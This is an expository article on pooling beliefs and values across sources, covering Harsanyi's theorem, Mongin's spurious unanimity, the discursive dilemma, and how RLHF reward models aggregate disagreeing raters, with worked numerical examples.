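In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested such rules by training agents in simple simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent must decide whether to harm one person to save several. The agents divided their credence between moral theories, each represented by its own reward function. One training method used voting among the theories, and the other rescaled their preferences to equal variance. Agents that divided their credence could behave less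 extremely than agents committed to a single theory. The experiments also ran into the problem of exchange rates, since nothing in two unrelated reward functions determines how to trade one off against the other. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the theories' scores and the agents' credences, so the results show how the rules work but are not evidence about which compromises are right.

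## Theorems on pooling beliefs and values from many sources

A weighted average of value systems respects every unanimous judgment as long as the systems share beliefs about the facts. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a converse, that a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the sources also disagree about the facts, no pooled agent can generally respect all their shared preferences unless one source dictates its preferences.

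### Harsanyi's theorem

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes Harsanyi's setting, in which the group and every individual in it rank lotteries by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant.

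In the proof, the indifference condition implies that the individuals' expected utilities for a lottery determine the group's. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each individual the average of their expected utilities for the two, and it gives the group the average of its own. The function from the individuals' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it is linear.

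A group that scores each option by its lowest value to any member breaks this rule. With two members, it gives 0 to an option worth (100, 0) and 0 to one worth (0, 100), but 50 to a coin toss between them, so it isn't maximizing the expected value of any utility function.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the problem of exchange rates between moral theories remains. The weights can even be negative, unless the group is also required to prefer whatever everyone prefers.

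### When beliefs differ too

Suppose act *a* has a different outcome depending on whether event E happens. Source 1 gives E a probability of 0.9 and values *a* at 1 if E happens and −2 if not. Source 2 gives E a probability of 0.1 and values *a* at −2 if E happens and 1 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Each source expects 0.7 from *a*, so both accept it. An agent that averages their beliefs and values separately expects −0.5 and rejects it:

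| Belief about E | Values | Expected value of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Source 1 | 0.7 |
| Source 2 | Source 2 | 0.7 |
| Source 1 | Source 2 | −1.7 |
| Source 2 | Source 1 | −1.7 |
| Average | Average | −0.5 |

The last row is the mean of the other four. Averaging beliefs and values separately gives half the weight to combinations that neither source holds. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Howard Raiffa described this kind of reversal in 1968 and thought the separate averages gave the right answer.

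Other ways of pooling don't solve the problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that the group's beliefs depend only on individual beliefs and its values only on individual values. If the pooling method also preserves unanimous beliefs and preferences, one person's beliefs must always become the group's. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that the conflict arises even with two people.

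Philippe Mongin proved a more general version in 1995, for groups that reason as each member does, with one set of probabilities and one utility for each outcome. Two more bets show why the result holds. Suppose the pooled agent assigns E a probability of q and gives each source's values some positive weight.

- In the first bet, source 1 wins 1 if E happens and loses 8 if not, and source 2 has no stake. Source 1 expects 0.1, so the pooled agent should accept, which requires q > 8/9.
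- In the second, source 2 wins 1 if E does *not* happen and loses 8 if it does, and source 1 has no stake. Source 2 also expects 0.1, so the pooled agent should accept, which requires q < 1/9.

No q satisfies both conditions. Adding a tiny sure bonus for the source without a stake makes both sources strictly prefer each bet and hardly changes the limits. The only way to avoid this result is to give one source's values no weight. Mongin (2015) explains in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that this is a form of dictatorship, and that it follows if the group must follow unanimous preferences only when everyone's preference is strict. If the group must also side with a single person who cares when everyone else is indifferent, no rule works. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to more flexible models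 of preference.

Averaging the two expected values gives 0.7 and keeps the agreement, but the result doesn't behave like an agent with one set of values. If the agent were certain to get the outcome that *a* produces when E happens, the value of that same outcome in the average would still be 0.7 if E happens and −1.7 if not.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin argues that the pooled agent need not respect the agreement on *a*, because the agreement is *spurious*, meaning that the sources accept the same act for contradictory reasons. An observer needs reasons to follow a shared preference, and the only reasons available are those of the individuals. If these conflict, the agreement doesn't determine whether the observer should follow the preference.

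Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one is badly mistaken. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds voting rule because each side expects to have two thirds of the votes.

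Act *a* is like the duel. If E happens, *a* is worth 1 to source 1 and −2 to source 2. If E doesn't happen, it is worth −2 to source 1 and 1 to source 2. The average value is −0.5 either way, so when both sources' values count equally, the pooled choice to reject *a* is right whatever the probability of E, even though neither source endorses it.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's possible outcomes. The agent that rejects *a* meets this weaker condition. They prove that the condition holds exactly when the group's beliefs are a weighted sum of individual beliefs and its values are a weighted sum of individual values.

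Mongin doubts that an observer should have to adopt a probability even when everyone agrees on it. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will say 10%, since the other person would have to draw white too. If both say 10%, an observer who knows the setup can infer that both drew white, so the number is certain to be even. Averaging their estimates discards this evidence and still gives 10%.

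Agreement can also be spurious when everyone accepts the same facts. In another of Mongin's examples, everyone knows that a bridge will destroy a traditional way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each thinks its benefit outweighs the harm, so both support the bridge. Mongin concludes that their agreement does not establish which effects are good, so an observer must decide that. This goes further than the argument about the duel, because neither group has made a factual mistake. If the observer gives both groups' values positive weight, Harsanyi's theorem still supports building the bridge.

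### One learner with two hypotheses

The two sources could instead be one learner's hypotheses. If the learner thinks that one of them is right about both the facts and the values, and that each is equally likely to be the right one, the expected value of *a* is 0.7. The mixed combinations in the table then have probability zero, so −0.5 would be a miscalculation. If the learner thinks the facts and the values are independent, all four combinations are equally likely and −0.5 is correct.

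The learner that accepts *a* can also explain why it values the same outcome differently in different events. If E happens, Bayes' rule raises the weight of source 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, because source 1 thought E more likely. The event is evidence about which values are right. The impossibility theorems don't apply to this learner, because they require the value of an outcome to be independent of the event.

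When a learner infers values from behavior, its beliefs about values often depend on its beliefs about facts. If a well-informed commuter avoids a bridge, the bridge may be closed or she may dislike crossing it. A learner that then finds the bridge open should become more confident that she dislikes crossing it. Averaging over the facts and her values separately would lose this connection.

New evidence also affects a group and a learner differently. Suppose a report appears that had a 90% chance of appearing if E is true and a 10% chance if not. If the sources update before the group averages, their probabilities for E rise from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.5, which average 0.744. If the group averages first, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A Bayesian learner gets 0.9 in either order because it also shifts weight to the source that predicted the report better, changing the weights from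 equal to 0.82 and 0.18.

Members of a group may want to keep equal influence. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that such a group can still choose and update rationally if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted *geometric* mean. Under a continuity condition and a minimal form of unanimity, no other rules allow this. In the example, the members' odds after the report are 81 to 1 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. But before the report the geometric mean gives a probability of 0.5, so this group also rejects *a*.

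### Majorities that contradict themselves

Pooling yes-or-no judgments can produce an outright contradiction. Three advisers must decide whether to approve a drug, which requires it to be both safe and effective:

| | Safe | Effective | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser is consistent, but a majority considers the drug safe, a majority considers it effective, and a majority rejects it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For linked propositions like these, no rule can accept every consistent set of judgments a person might hold, treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give complete and consistent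 results.

Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction. If each adviser is certain, the averages are ⅔ for safe, ⅔ for effective and ⅓ for both. These are consistent, because the remaining ⅔ is split between "safe only" and "effective only". The contradiction appears only when the panel rounds each average to yes or no. Rounding an average of stumps to a label similarly created patterns that no stump could produce. A learner avoids the dilemma if it keeps its probabilities until it has to act.

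If the panel votes only on the requirements and lets the results determine its decision, it can approve a drug that every adviser would reject. Suppose there are three advisers and three requirements, and each adviser thinks a different requirement is unmet. All three advisers would reject the drug, but each requirement passes by two votes to one. Mongin (2008) compares such conflicts to spurious unanimity and attributes them to the unanimity condition.

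Whether the panel should approve depends on what the votes mean. If exactly one adviser is right about everything, the drug certainly fails. Alternatively, each adviser might be independently right about each requirement 90% of the time. If each requirement was also equally likely to be met or unmet before the vote, a two-to-one vote that it is met makes that 90% likely. The probability that all three requirements are met is then about 73%, so approval could be the better decision.

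### What a reward model learns from mixed raters

RLHF usually fits one reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out how this combines the preferences of raters who disagree. They let a person's utility u(a, z) depend on the response *a* and on a *hidden context* z, which is anything that affects the judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The data show only p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which *a* beats *b*.

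Their theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a separate score r(a) for every response. The standard Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. Apart from a small regularization term, the fitted scores satisfy

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The right side is proportional to the Borda count of *a*, and the left side rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often gets a higher score.

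The Borda count does not reflect how much people care. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but answers that mention the grant win only 20% of comparisons with answers that omit it, so training removes the mention.

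The count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose half the raters rank four responses X, Z, W, Y and the other half rank them Y, Z, W, X. Z wins ⅔ of its comparisons, while X and Y each win half of theirs, so Z gets the highest score although no rater ranks it first. Without W, which every rater ranks below Z, the other three would tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. They also prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Because voters can gain by voting strategically under the Borda count, raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

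Their experiment used a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers hid which instruction each rater had followed. They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Some of the models predicted a distribution of scores for each response, and the cautious version judged a response by the lowest 1% of that distribution:

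| Training data and score | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score failed about half as often as the single score but was slightly less accurate. The improvement came from the caution, since the average of the predicted distribution did worse than the single score. The test measured which of two answers a reward model scores higher, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with that model would behave.

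### Rejecting what every rater prefers

A reward model whose scores must be a linear function of the responses' features can score one response above another that every rater prefers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen with any of the usual convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, even if each rater's own scores are linear in the same features. The fitted model's ranking can also differ from one that a majority supports on every pair, even when some linear function of the features produces the majority's ranking.

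Their proof uses six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, need only four. The following numbers illustrate their construction. Two of three raters care only about usefulness and the third only about politeness:

| Response | Usefulness | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, slightly improved | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.016 |
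| Q | 1 | −1.52 | 0.46 |
| R | 4 | −4.88 | 0.86 |

All three raters prefer the improved P to the original, but the fitted model scores the improved version lower. The raters disagree about every other pair, and the best compromise scores P at roughly 0, Q at 0.5 and R at 0.9. With only two features, these scores nearly determine both weights, at about −0.776 for usefulness and −0.813 for politeness. The two versions of P are almost identical, so misranking them adds very little to the loss, and the total loss is lowest when the model fits the other comparisons and gets this one wrong.

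Hollender and Kraiczy treat the raters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that developers want a model to follow. They also show that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee a solution. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their weights, they construct data that still cause a violation. But the constructions grow with the model, and a polynomial of degree 10 takes 112 carefully placed responses, so the theorem gives little idea of how often large reward models fail on ordinary data.

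Ge and colleagues prove that when scores must be linear, any rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of responses can violate unanimity. They propose a rule that builds the ranking from the top down. It gives each place to the remaining response with the most majority victories, provided that some linear score can produce the resulting ranking and respect every unanimous preference.

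Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training but change the data. For linear rewards, they prove that unanimity holds under suitable assumptions if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction of feature space and always by the same distance, though majority rankings can still fail. In tests on synthetic and real preferences, the algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) produced fewer violations of both kinds than a standard linear fit.

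### How much average utility the pooling loses

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from pooling by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices.

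Some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value response *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The average utility is 0.2 for *a* and 0.08 for each alternative. Yet *a* wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because σ flattens out and hides how strongly the minority feels. If each user supplies only one comparison, the paper proves that no method can guarantee a distortion below

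(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy.

Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. Suppose 97% of users value *a*, *b* and *c* at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. The data compare *a* and *b* almost exclusively with *c*, which wins nearly every time. But *b* wins 3.6% of its comparisons with *c* and *a* wins only 3.2%, so *b* gets a higher score than *a*. If the base model almost never writes *c*, the KL limit prevents RLHF from choosing *c*, so it chooses *b*. The average utility of *b* is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for *a*. In a similar example at β = 10, the ratio is about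 500.

These are worst cases, and the exponential-loss result depends on training data that differ greatly from what the base model writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such a loss can occur when the two match. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists a 2026 reply with a more favorable title, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

Other researchers replace the single average with methods that maximize the utility of the worst-off group or personalize the model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also studies rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

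### Disagreement that more data can't remove

Rater disagreement and a reward model's own uncertainty can look alike because both appear as a spread of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their predicted distributions represent only rater disagreement, which remains even with unlimited data. An ensemble measures mainly the model's uncertainty. If five flexible reward models train on enough comparisons from the same mixed population, all five converge on the same Borda ranking. All five would score leaving out the Pell Grant above mentioning it, and neither their average nor their minimum would show how much some students lose.

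Harsanyi's theorem also applies to a single learner whose hypotheses differ only in values. The learner's credences then help set the weights, but it still has to choose a common unit. The limits on distortion don't necessarily apply, because they arise when comparisons omit the strength of preferences. A learner that already has full scores on a common scale for each candidate reward function can average them directly.

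The unanimity failure found by Ge and colleagues can affect a learner that uses its hypotheses like raters, for instance by having several reward models label pairs of responses and then fitting one simpler model to the labels. Averaging the hypotheses' scores instead avoids it. In the example with usefulness and politeness, averaging the three raters' own weights gives ⅔ for usefulness and ⅓ for politeness, and the improved P scores higher than the original.
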